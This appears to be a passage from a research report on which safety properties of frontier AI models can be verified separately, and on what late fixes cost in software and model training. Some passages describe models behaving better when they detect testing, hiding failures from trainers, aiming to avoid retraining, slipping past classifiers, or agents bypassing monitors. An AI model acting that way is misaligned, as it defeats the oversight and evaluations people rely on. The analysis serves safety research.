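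Franco and Gershenson's theorem covers only tests that sort every pair correctly, so a stricter test can still be useful. The developer could approve only agents that never request a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. Any group of approved agents would then be safe in the theorem's sense. But the test would reject some agents that would have been harmless with the right partners, and it would miss harm that several individually harmless requests produce together, as with the customer records.

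Spera's model describes the ingredients of a harm but not safeguards, and this limitation matters for R2.6. In the model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing something can never make a system more dangerous, which is plainly false when the thing removed is a monitor.

### Requirements on sets of runs

A requirement that a system never run a forbidden command can be checked one run at a time, using only the record of that run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call this kind of requirement a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Formally, a trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ⊆ P.

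Secrecy is different. If a member of the public asks a computer a question and gets the answer "1", that run alone doesn't show whether the answer revealed a secret. One also has to look at other runs to see what the answer could have been if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a policy called noninterference, under which the actions of users with high security clearance don't affect what users with low clearance see. They also give the example of average response time over all runs, since whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

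A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces that specifies which whole systems are acceptable. A system T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

This distinction affects what happens when programmers turn a loose specification into a precise one. The specification may permit several behaviours, of which they keep only some. A trace property survives this, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every run in a smaller set. A hyperproperty may not survive. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit *h*:

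| System | Possible outputs if *h* = 0 | Possible outputs if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: outputs 0, 1 or *h* | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Refined: always outputs *h* | 0 | 1 |

The policy requires that the possible outputs not depend on the secret, and the original system satisfies it. The refined system does only what the original could do, yet it reveals the secret every time. The same thing can happen on a login page. Suppose the specification permits two error messages, and a programmer uses one for unknown names and the other for wrong passwords, which lets strangers find out who has an account.

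A stricter policy avoids the problem. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of noninterference in which any two runs that start with the same public information must end with the same public information. Only a conflicting pair of runs can violate this policy, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. The paper also extends contracts to hyperproperties, so the method can handle secrecy. But the strict policy rejects even the original system in the table, which can give different outputs from the same public start. It would also reject a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

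Success-rate requirements, too, apply to sets of runs. A monitor that blocks 90% of all attempts may block none of a particular agent's attempts if that agent uses only methods the monitor misses.

### Leveson's argument and the reply to it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their individual components. In her view, nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant around it. She stresses that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

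One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the spacecraft's legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown, as its designers had intended, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

Advocates of contracts accept much of this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. They propose including the model's surroundings in the contract, such as sensor quality, operating conditions and permitted delays. A component that detects pedestrians should also report how uncertain it is and where its detections are reliable. When its assumptions fail, it should report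 the result as unknown.

On this view, the statement "the valve is safe" is incomplete without a list of the assumptions it depends on. The lander's software relied on the legs sending a signal only after touchdown. If somebody had written that assumption down and compared it with what the legs were guaranteed to do, they would have found the mismatch.

The main disagreement is over that condition. Contracts help engineers check the assumptions they have stated, but many of the accidents that concern Leveson come from unstated ones. The reply is strongest for narrow connections, such as a sensor that sends one number, because there are few assumptions to list. It is much weaker for agents that exchange ordinary language. Bensalem and colleagues limit their architecture to single agents and consider several agents the most important extension once they have solved the remaining single-agent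 problems. Franco and Gershenson discuss a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board that one of the agents had opened. A contract written before the agents started work would probably not have covered that board.

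## Which properties of a frontier model can be verified separately

Some parts of an AI system depend on their surroundings much more than others, so a developer has to work out which results one team can establish alone.

The table sorts nine properties into three groups. A property is separately verifiable if a checker can determine whether it holds by examining one part, under assumptions that engineers can also check. It is separately measurable if tests of one part give a meaningful number, but relating that number to harm requires assumptions about attackers, users or later training, which are much harder to check. A whole-system property has no definite value until the model is in use with particular instructions, tools and people.

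| Group | Property | What a team can show alone | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately verifiable | Memory safety of supporting software | No input of a stated kind makes the program misuse memory | Other kinds of bug |
| | Access rights | An agent's account can reach only the listed systems | Harm done with permitted access |
| | Source of an output | The output came from a given set of weights | Whether the output is harmful |
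| Separately measurable | Miss rate of a misuse classifier | The share of test requests it misses | How real attackers word their requests |
| | Refusal rate | The share of test requests the model declines | Other wordings, other settings, later training |
| | Absence of a subject from the training data | Roughly how many relevant documents remain | Whether the model can get the knowledge elsewhere |
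| Whole-system | Honesty across contexts | Honest answers in the situations tested | All other situations |
| | Absence of harmful aims | No sign of such aims in the tests | Aims that the tests did not bring out |
| | Harmlessness in combination | Each output or agent is harmless by itself | What several of them make possible together |

### Memory safety

Users reach a model through a lot of ordinary software, which decodes uploaded images, unpacks compressed files and passes text between computers. Faults in such software are common. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

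A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to its data. If an image decoder lacks this property, a specially made picture may let an attacker take over the computer that opens it and perhaps copy the weights, which would violate R1.5. Memory safety can be verified separately because it depends only on the program's code and on how the processor runs it, both of which have exact definitions. Verifying it does not require predicting what the AI model will do, because the model's text is just another input to the program.

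Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs.

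Fuzzing can't try every input, so a program that passes may still have a fault. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 library entry points would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and a typical one was about 600,000. No person had to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checked each proof against its specification. A reader who doubts Claude's reasoning therefore needs to trust only Rocq and the specification. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

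The guarantees cover only memory errors on inputs up to a set size. One of the bugs that Claude found appeared only with an image of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a correct proof that stopped at 10 megabytes would have missed it. The proofs also concern test programs built from the libraries, so they don't cover a product that calls a library in some other way. РБК-Украина notes that the test programs were single-threaded (they did one thing at a time) and ran on a processor design called RISC-V, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. A company's servers typically do many things at once on other processors. The project shows that proofs on this scale have become affordable, but it did not verify any AI company's service.

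*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents were used to verify parts of a widely used compression library. Over 1,595 sessions on one function, the agents wrote proofs and the proof assistant Rocq checked them, while people kept control of the specifications, which define what must be proved. The results hold under stated conditions on the inputs and under contracts imported for other code. In 2024 somebody hid malicious code in the same library. A memory-safety proof gives little protection against such an attack, because a backdoor can handle memory correctly.

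A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes one in Caliptra, a "root of trust", which is the component of a chip that checks the rest of the machine's software. The flaw could have let Caliptra run software it had not verified.

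The researchers also tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs. It found 11 by reviewing the source code alone, and 20 when they also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in knowing the rule, which is a good reason to write requirements down even when nobody plans to prove that the code meets them.

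A written rule can also be wrong or incomplete. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that somebody must specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, told Inc. Russia that developers who let AI write the specifications may get a false sense of security. Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis said that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code.

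### Access rights

Access rights limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals or instructions. For example, if an agent's account cannot read the payroll, a cleverly worded instruction will not give it access. A checker can therefore examine access rights without understanding the model. To check R2.2, which requires that an agent hold only the permissions its task needs, the checker lists everything the agent's account can open, change or send and compares the list with the task.

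The checker has to examine all the settings together. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects. In the 11 that served logged-in users, Claude found 61 combinations of settings that weakened the controls on people who had not yet logged in. In one case, one setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate and another switched that requirement off, so a person who checked only the first would have approved it. The software accepted both settings without a warning, and the problem went unnoticed for more than two decades.

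The software that enforces the rights must also work. The researchers who studied logic bugs found one in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of certain files without being granted that right. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a framework for verifying the core of an operating system with AI agents. The framework covers the processor's privilege levels and page tables, which keep one program out of another's memory. Its target is xv6, a small operating system for teaching, so a verified data centre is still a long way off.

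It is possible to verify that an agent's account cannot reach the payroll, but even a perfect result does not show that the agent is safe. An agent that may send email can send a confidential file to the wrong person, and two agents whose access rights are harmless separately can pool them through a shared folder.

### Where an output came from

Test results showing that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests matter to the public only if the public service runs the same weights. An intruder, a disloyal employee or an ordinary fault could substitute other weights or change an answer on its way to the user.

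In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on the systems that serve the company's users. While building it, Anthropic also began to sign all its internal token traffic. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a digital signature is a code, computed with a secret key, that no longer matches if the signed data changes. By the time of the update, the signatures had caught one fault, which Anthropic called extremely rare and benign.

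This property can be verified separately because a model's weights are a fixed list of numbers, and the calculation that turns them into an answer is exactly defined. A checker could repeat a sample of the calculations on a trusted copy of the weights and compare the results. The checker must allow for small rounding differences between chips and know the random choices used in the original calculations. The remaining assumptions mostly concern ordinary security, such as keeping the key secret and the trusted copy intact.

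Anthropic first called the project "provable inference", where inference means running a trained model. It now prefers "inference verification", because there are several ways to gain high assurance and the old name suggested a narrower approach. The check covers only whether an answer came from the correct weights, so a lie or a recipe for a toxin passes if those weights produced it.

### Numbers that depend on assumptions

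A misuse classifier is a filter, usually a smaller AI model, that labels requests or answers as dangerous. A developer who measures a miss rate of 2% and concludes that 2% of dangerous requests will get past the classifier in use is making several assumptions:

- Real requests resemble the test requests.
- Every request and answer passes through the classifier.
- Nobody has changed the classifier, or its threshold for blocking, since the test.

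The second assumption does not hold for certain trusted users, because Anthropic deliberately exempts them from its classifiers. For these users, the protection depends on how well the company checks who they are.

The first is the hardest to defend, because attackers adapt. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the outsiders it had paid to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. A miss rate measured only against those people would have been too low. The company says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A developer can still verify a narrower claim, such as "a 2% miss rate against these five methods of attack, as of October".

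Relying on refusal rates requires similar assumptions and a few more. Users must not try languages, disguises or long conversations that the testers left out. The weights, instructions and tools must be the same as in the test, since a model that declines a request in a chat window might comply when the same request is step 40 of a long task. The model must also not behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Finally, the developer assumes that dangerous help can be recognised in a single request. A model that refuses every request for a complete method may still answer ten innocent-looking questions whose answers together provide that method.

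Even measuring whether a subject is absent from the training data (R1.2) is difficult. If specialists read 3,000 documents chosen at random from the filtered data and find none that explains a listed step, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the documents explain one. In a collection of one billion documents, nearly a million could still do so.

A better test is to plant 1,000 relevant documents before the filter runs and count how many get through. If 10 do, the filter misses about 1%, so about 200 would remain if the original data contained 20,000 such documents. This estimate assumes the planted documents resemble the real ones. A filter that catches textbook chapters may miss the same facts in a scanned table or a forum post in another language.

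Inferring what the model can do from what its training data leaves out requires three further assumptions: the model can't work out the missing steps from harmless science, later training doesn't supply them, and neither does a search tool or a user's own document. Filtering experiments can test the first assumption for a particular model. The other two depend on decisions that people will make months later.

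These numbers are useful even if the assumptions are doubtful. If a classifier's miss rate on an unchanged test rises from 2% to 10% after an update, the team knows something has gone wrong, regardless of what attackers are doing.

### Properties that belong to the whole system

Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker knows. If a coding agent reports that "all tests passed", a checker needs the test record to tell whether the report is true, and a record of what the agent saw to tell whether a false report was a lie or a mistake. The report and the model's weights don't provide enough information to settle this. To verify honesty across contexts, a checker also has to examine a set of runs, because a model could be truthful with customers and still hide failures from the engineers who train it.

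A model's aims are even harder to observe. A model that aims to avoid being retrained and a model that aims to be helpful may give identical answers as long as helpfulness serves both aims. Their answers would differ only in situations where the two aims conflict, and testers may not think of those situations or be able to stage them convincingly. An agent's aims also depend on its instructions, its stored notes and messages from other agents.

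Harmlessness in combination is not a property of any single part, as the example of the agents with the customer records showed. The same problem arises with one model and one user. A translation of a technical manual, a list of suppliers and a corrected calculation may each be harmless but together give the user what they need to cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting, tools and downstream systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

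Of these three placings, the one for harmful aims is the most open to dispute. If a model had a stable aim, its weights would presumably contain some trace of it, and a good enough method of reading weights could find that trace before anyone connected the model to tools. Harmful aims would then be at least separately measurable, so their placing depends on how well anyone can read a model's weights.

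### Why the weights have no ready-made modules

Programmers deliberately divide software into modules that exchange only the data their designers agreed on. If one module checks passwords and another sends email, a tester can run the password module alone, and a programmer can rewrite the email module without changing the password module.

Developers do not divide a model's weights into components that can be verified separately. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the model's errors and does not require any particular arrangement, so the same weights can contribute to answers about both cooking and chemistry. There is no defined interface between "knowing chemistry" and "declining to explain it" where a tester could check what passes from one to the other. Some models contain separate blocks of weights called "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. But training determines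 what each block does, and that role need not match any subject a safety team cares about.

Interpretability research tries to find out afterwards how a model produces its answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the internal steps a Claude model used to answer individual questions. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found signals for "Texas" as an intermediate step before the answer "Austin". By October 2026, according to Anthropic, interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence.

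This work gives developers a source of evidence besides the model's behaviour. If a model answers correctly but its internal signals suggest that it has recognised a test, testers have reason to doubt that it would answer the same way in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026) that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. That claim is too sweeping given such results, but they are still right to conclude that safety arguments based on understanding the components cannot fully apply to these models.

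Safety claims are hard to verify because they are usually claims that something is absent. Researchers learn something definite if they find signals associated with deception, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong place. Only a nearly complete account of the model would show that deception is absent. Tracing the steps behind one answer also doesn't show which steps the model will use for the next.

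Researchers can estimate how much their methods miss by training "model organisms", which are models with a known bad aim, and then trying to detect that aim. Anthropic has used them to challenge its own arguments about alignment, though not as extensively as it had intended. If a method detected the planted aim in 9 models out of 10, that would be a real measurement, but it would rest on the assumption that accidental aims look like planted ones. This is the same kind of assumption as the one about planted documents. Interpretability may therefore move some claims about aims from the whole-system group to the separately measurable group, but it has not made any of them separately verifiable.

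### Why later training can undo an earlier result

When a programmer changes the email module, a proof about the password module usually still holds, and the checking software can confirm it. Further training, however, can change any of a model's weights. Suppose a team trains a model until it declines 99% of dangerous requests, and a second team then trains it to finish long programming tasks. If the second team rewards finished tasks but not refusals, nothing in its training protects the refusals, and a model that learns to persist with difficult tasks may become less likely to decline any request.

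The 99% refusal rate was measured on one saved copy of the weights, so the developer has to measure it again on the next one. The developer also has to recheck interpretability evidence, because signals that researchers identified in one copy may have a different role in the next.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so these companies cannot assume that the system they checked is the one they are running. Inference verification could help if the supplier offered it to customers, because they could then detect that the weights had changed and know to repeat their tests.

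### Whether the safety argument can be split by stage

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a frontier model, a developer could write one case for the model's whole life or separate cases for stages such as pretraining and deployment.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) oppose separate safety cases for different stages. They criticise the "pretraining safety case" proposed by Hilton and colleagues because it would split up steps that affect one another. They also criticise Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on the decision to deploy, arguing that a case limited to deployment amounts to saying that a system is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft, they argue, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout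 development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They want a single "through-life" case that runs from development until the system is retired. It would include early choices, such as whether to change the pretraining to limit knowledge of weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow.

The objection to a pretraining case fits R1 well. Such a case might show that the model knows none of the listed steps, but a search tool added a year later would make that result almost irrelevant. A case that covered only deployment could report excellent refusal rates but omit what the model would reveal if the refusals failed.

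The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. An aircraft engineer can usually explain how a design decision makes a wing stronger, but AI developers often can't explain how a decision will affect a model, as the failed data filter for gpt-oss showed. Careful decisions are therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a wing, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished system. Feakins and colleagues rely mainly on decades of practice in other industries, and don't compare AI projects that kept a through-life case with those that didn't.

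Lee and colleagues propose a library of templates and patterns for safety cases. The patterns are "modular components" that developers can combine. One pattern is for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. The developer argues that the new system is no riskier than the existing way of doing the job. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders. A government department might use this pattern for such a system, and another department might reuse the form of the argument with its own evidence. Other patterns deal with model updates, risk thresholds and capabilities that appear only in testing.

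These modules are pieces of reasoning, and none corresponds to a stage of development. Lee and colleagues also expect work on the case to begin at design time and to continue with updates after each round of testing, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask for. The two papers differ more over how much developers can rely on older methods. Feakins and colleagues think the lessons of safety engineering remain appropriate for frontier AI, while Lee and colleagues think the traditional logic is insufficient on its own, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand.

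Reusable arguments carry a risk that the first paper calls "paper safety", meaning a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. A developer could take an argument that a chat model cannot plan a cyberattack and apply it to an agent with a browser and a week to work. The argument would still be sound in form, but it would rest on a false assumption about the agent's tools.

A single case still has to support decisions made at different times. Whoever decides whether post-training may begin, for example, can't wait for evidence from the public release. The team can keep one argument with one top claim, such as R1, and record an interim conclusion at each gate as a contract. After pretraining, the contract might read: "the model cannot supply the listed steps, provided that later training does not teach them and no tool can look them up". If a manager later wanted to add web search, the proposal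 would break a written assumption, and the team would have to reopen that part of the case and show that refusals and filters are strong enough without that assumption.

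## What late fixes cost in ordinary software

A manager deciding whether to postpone a safety requirement needs to know how much more it will cost later. Only old and thin evidence supports the belief, held by most software engineers, that a fault costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a system. The largest study of the question found almost no such effect.

### The delayed issue effect

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, call this belief the delayed issue effect and define it precisely enough for data to contradict it. The delay is the gap between the phase of a project in which somebody introduces a fault and the phase in which somebody removes it. The difficulty is the time or money that the removal takes. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the costs of fixing a fault in successive phases, the cost in phase j is "very much more" when

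m_j > m₁ + m₂ + … + m_(j−1)

Costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours meet this condition in every phase after the first, but costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours do not, because 3 is not greater than 1 + 2. So the effect requires costs to roughly double with each phase.

The usual explanation for why late fixes cost more is that later work builds on earlier work. Menzies and colleagues quote the software writer Steve McConnell, who points out that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation.

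How fast the cost of a change rises during a project affects how a team should plan. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of Agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and expect their plans to change. Beck argued that if the cost rose slowly, a team should make decisions as late as possible and build only what it needed, but that his method would be impossible if the cost rose steeply.

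### Where the numbers come from

The computer scientist Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that software defects cost more to fix the later they are found. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains the best-known version of the cost curve, based on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. It shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold on larger projects before the software is delivered. Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether two of the four sources measured working time or money, and none of the four published its data points. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on the folklore of software engineering and considers the evidence behind the curve below any reasonable standard of research.

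A NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), estimated even larger numbers. If fixing a requirements error costs 1 unit during the requirements phase, the same fix costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. These figures come from three estimation methods, one of which used a hypothetical project, and assume a mix of hardware and software like that of a large spacecraft or military aircraft. Hardware probably accounts for some of the increase, because a late change may mean rebuilding physical parts.

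Stecklein and colleagues cited nine earlier estimates in support. Menzies and colleagues checked those estimates and found that only one, from Boehm's book, was based on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

Companies have reported similar ratios. Forrest Shull, later one of Menzies's co-authors, ran workshops on the subject with other researchers. A participant from Toshiba put the ratio between early fixes and fixes after delivery at 1:137 for large projects, and one from IBM put it at 1:117. Neither supplied the raw data, so nobody else can check the figures.

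Much of the apparent support for the effect is repetition. When Menzies and colleagues traced citations, nearly all of them led back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. Several popular sources that relied on the book had together been cited more than 14,500 times. The researchers found only nine sources with data from real projects, including the four behind Boehm's curve. Copying has also introduced errors. For example, Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* describes a widely reproduced chart of defect costs whose axes differ from the original's. The Project Management Institute's *Cost of Change on Software Teams* still presents the exponential rise as Boehm's discovery and states that it holds for Agile teams too.

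Boehm became more cautious. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5:1.

Some older data suggest that late fixes don't always cost much more than early ones. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Records of more than 66,000 defects at Hughes Aircraft suggest that costs need not rise exponentially and may even fall from one phase to the next. But outsiders cannot check these data either.

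### The study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues had much better records, from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014. The projects included banking systems, web portals, design tools and medical devices, mostly in the United States and Mexico. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute. Developers log their working time in minutes, check their work against personal lists of common mistakes and then have colleagues inspect it. A coach reviews the records for errors.

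The developers logged their time against "plan items", such as an inspection or a test. The researchers subtracted interruptions, added up the time of everyone involved, and calculated

time to fix a defect = time spent on the plan item ÷ number of defects in it

If three people spend 30 minutes on an inspection and deal with six defects, the total is 90 minutes, so each defect counts as 15 minutes. This includes the time to find the defect and check the repair. The average doesn't show differences within a session, because it would be the same if five of the defects took 5 minutes each and the sixth took 65.

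When a long test finds only a few defects, the calculation can exaggerate the cost of each one. That would make late fixes look more expensive than they were, so it cannot explain why the researchers found so little increase in cost.

The table gives median times in minutes. A dash means that there were too few cases to report.

| Where the fault arose | First check reported | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
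|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

A requirements fault took 13 minutes to fix when the team caught it at review, 33 at integration test (when developers combine their code with other people's) and 24 at system test. A hundredfold increase from review would have meant nearly 22 hours.

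The researchers counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and more than trivially small. Only the difference for planning faults met both conditions. These faults took a median of 8 minutes at requirements review, 11 at design inspection and 24 at unit test, a threefold increase. They are also the only group whose medians meet the strict definition of "very much more", since 24 is greater than 8 + 11.

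The study found no other significant differences, but fix times may still have risen. The middle half of fix times for requirements faults spanned 108 minutes at system test, compared with 20 at review, and the slowest tenth took more than 126 minutes at system test and more than 42 at review. A doubling or tripling could easily go undetected in data this variable, but a hundredfold increase could not. The study is therefore strong evidence against Boehm's steep curve as a general law, but weak evidence against a modest rise.

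### Limits of the study

The typical project was small. The median team had about six people and worked for about 60 days. Among the projects that recorded product size, the median was roughly 4,200 lines of code. Menzies and colleagues tried dividing the projects into groups to see whether the effect appeared in some of them, but the two largest groups contained only 17 and 12 projects, too few to tell.

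The Team Software Process may also have made late fixes easier. Two of the researchers disclosed that they worked for the institute that developed it. The researchers argue that the process mainly records what a team does and is not a radical enough change to eliminate a widespread problem, but later in the paper they list it among methods designed to remove risk early. The teams had fixed 44% of their defects before coding began, and a less careful team might have left more of the difficult ones until the end.

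The records stop at delivery, where the largest ratios begin. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older curves already rise steeply before delivery, so some of that rise should have appeared in their own data. This is a good answer to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump at release, when customers have copies of the product and depend on it.

These figures have other limits for safety work. The researchers did not separate serious defects from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to comments and messages. They also measured only the developers' time, so a fault that took 20 minutes to repair would count as 20 minutes even if it had done great damage first. Nor do the figures show what it costs to postpone a requirement deliberately, because that is planned work rather than a defect.

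Nobody appears to have published a replication since. Greg Wilson, who had taught the rising curve for many years, accepted the new result in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021). Menzies and colleagues claim only that delayed issues are not always harder to resolve. They suggest that the effect may have been specific to the punch-card era, that it may occur only in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods may have reduced it.

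### What makes a late fix expensive

Project size is the best-supported condition, though the evidence is far from conclusive. Boehm's curve was flatter for small projects, and the Toshiba and IBM ratios came from large ones. Size may matter partly because more work depends on each early decision. Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, says that correcting a mistake costs more as the "distance" between making and detecting it grows. That distance might be the number of phases in between if a project has formal phases, or the amount of other code that depends on the mistake if the project is looser. By the second measure, an old fault should still be cheap to fix if nothing depends on it, while a new one in a heavily used component could be expensive. Jones also warns that advocates of early detection often forget that detection itself costs money.

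The kind of requirement matters too. Boehm and Basili name two major sources of avoidable rework. One is hasty requirements. The other is designing for normal conditions and trying to accommodate abnormal ones later, which can break the architecture, design and code. Safety requirements are mostly about abnormal conditions, so a team that postpones them risks this kind of breakage.

Settling a system's architecture (its main components and the connections between them) early can reduce the cost. The standard example is CCPDS-R, a million-line American missile-defence system built by TRW. Royce (1991), in *Pragmatic Quality Metrics for Evolutionary Software Development Models*, describes how the team first wrote the top-level components and their interfaces, with simple stand-ins for the missing parts so that this skeleton could run. On conventional projects, designs often passed their reviews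 on paper, and problems surfaced only when engineers put the components together, with little time left to solve them. The CCPDS-R team had to demonstrate working software at design reviews, so it found many of those problems earlier.

According to Menzies and colleagues, design changes on the CCPDS-R software project took about twice as much effort as changes during implementation and testing, and the effort per fix rose only slowly in those later phases. In InformIT's *Improving Software Economics, Part 4 of 7*, Royce concludes that the old rule that later fixes take much more effort "does not apply" to a project with a good architecture and an efficient process. The team still had to make changes that took a lot of effort, but it made more of them early.

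CCPDS-R is a single project, described by someone who helped develop its methods, and nobody built the same system conventionally for comparison. Royce's 1991 measurements also leave out the customer's changes to the requirements, because these tended to affect more of the system and varied too much. The measurements therefore cannot show that a good architecture makes it cheap to add a new requirement late.

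### Which conditions apply to frontier models

Late fixes to pretraining should be expensive because almost everything afterwards depends on the weights it produces, including the refusal training, the test results and much of the safety case. A developer that repeats a run because of a bad data filter must also repeat most of the work that followed. Menzies and colleagues allow for such cases in software, noting that the basic design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change late, even if teams can easily revise its radar displays.

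A good architecture protects less against costly late fixes in frontier AI than it did on CCPDS-R. Boehm and Basili explain that it keeps fixes cheap by confining them to small modules. A model's weights have no such modules. The nearest equivalent to Royce's skeleton is a trial run on a small model, but the small model doesn't grow into the finished system as the skeleton did.

The software around the model, such as an output filter (R1.4) or a monitor (R2.6), is much more like the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, so there is little reason to expect a hundredfold increase. But Ernst and colleagues warn that discovering mismatched assumptions late can force rework across a whole system. A monitor, for example, would be hard to add if the company had already built hundreds of internal tools that let agents bypass it.

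Post-training falls somewhere in between. Developers can easily undo a recent mistake by returning to a saved copy of the weights, but a fault they discover after several more rounds of training could be much harder to fix, since going back would also discard the later rounds.

Publishing a model's weights limits later fixes more than delivering software usually does, because the developer cannot repair the copies that other people hold, however much it spends.

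The expectation about pretraining also assumes that fixing a fault means repeating the stage that caused it. A developer might instead teach the finished model to refuse questions about what the filter missed, which would cost far less than a new pretraining run. The cost of omitting the filter therefore depends largely on how well such substitutes work, which experiments on models can test.

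## What late safety work costs in model training

Whether a developer should repeat pretraining to fix a bad data filter or repair the finished model instead depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **The developer's cost** is the computing, staff time and delay that adding the safeguard takes.
- **The strength of the safeguard** is how well it works on the model as the developer leaves it.
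- **The attacker's cost** is how much further training somebody with a copy of the weights needs to undo it. A safeguard that takes a lot of training to undo has high tamper resistance.

A safeguard can suppress a capability strongly at first and still be easy to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared data filtering with unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. On medical text, the unlearned model initially had three times the loss (a standard measure of prediction error) of a filtered model. But a few steps of further training on medical text eliminated much of the unlearned model's loss, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

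Most experiments on the timing of safety work measure the resources an attacker needs to remove a safeguard. They can show that a late safeguard is easy to remove, but not that adding it takes a lot of resources.

### Filtering compared with post-training safeguards

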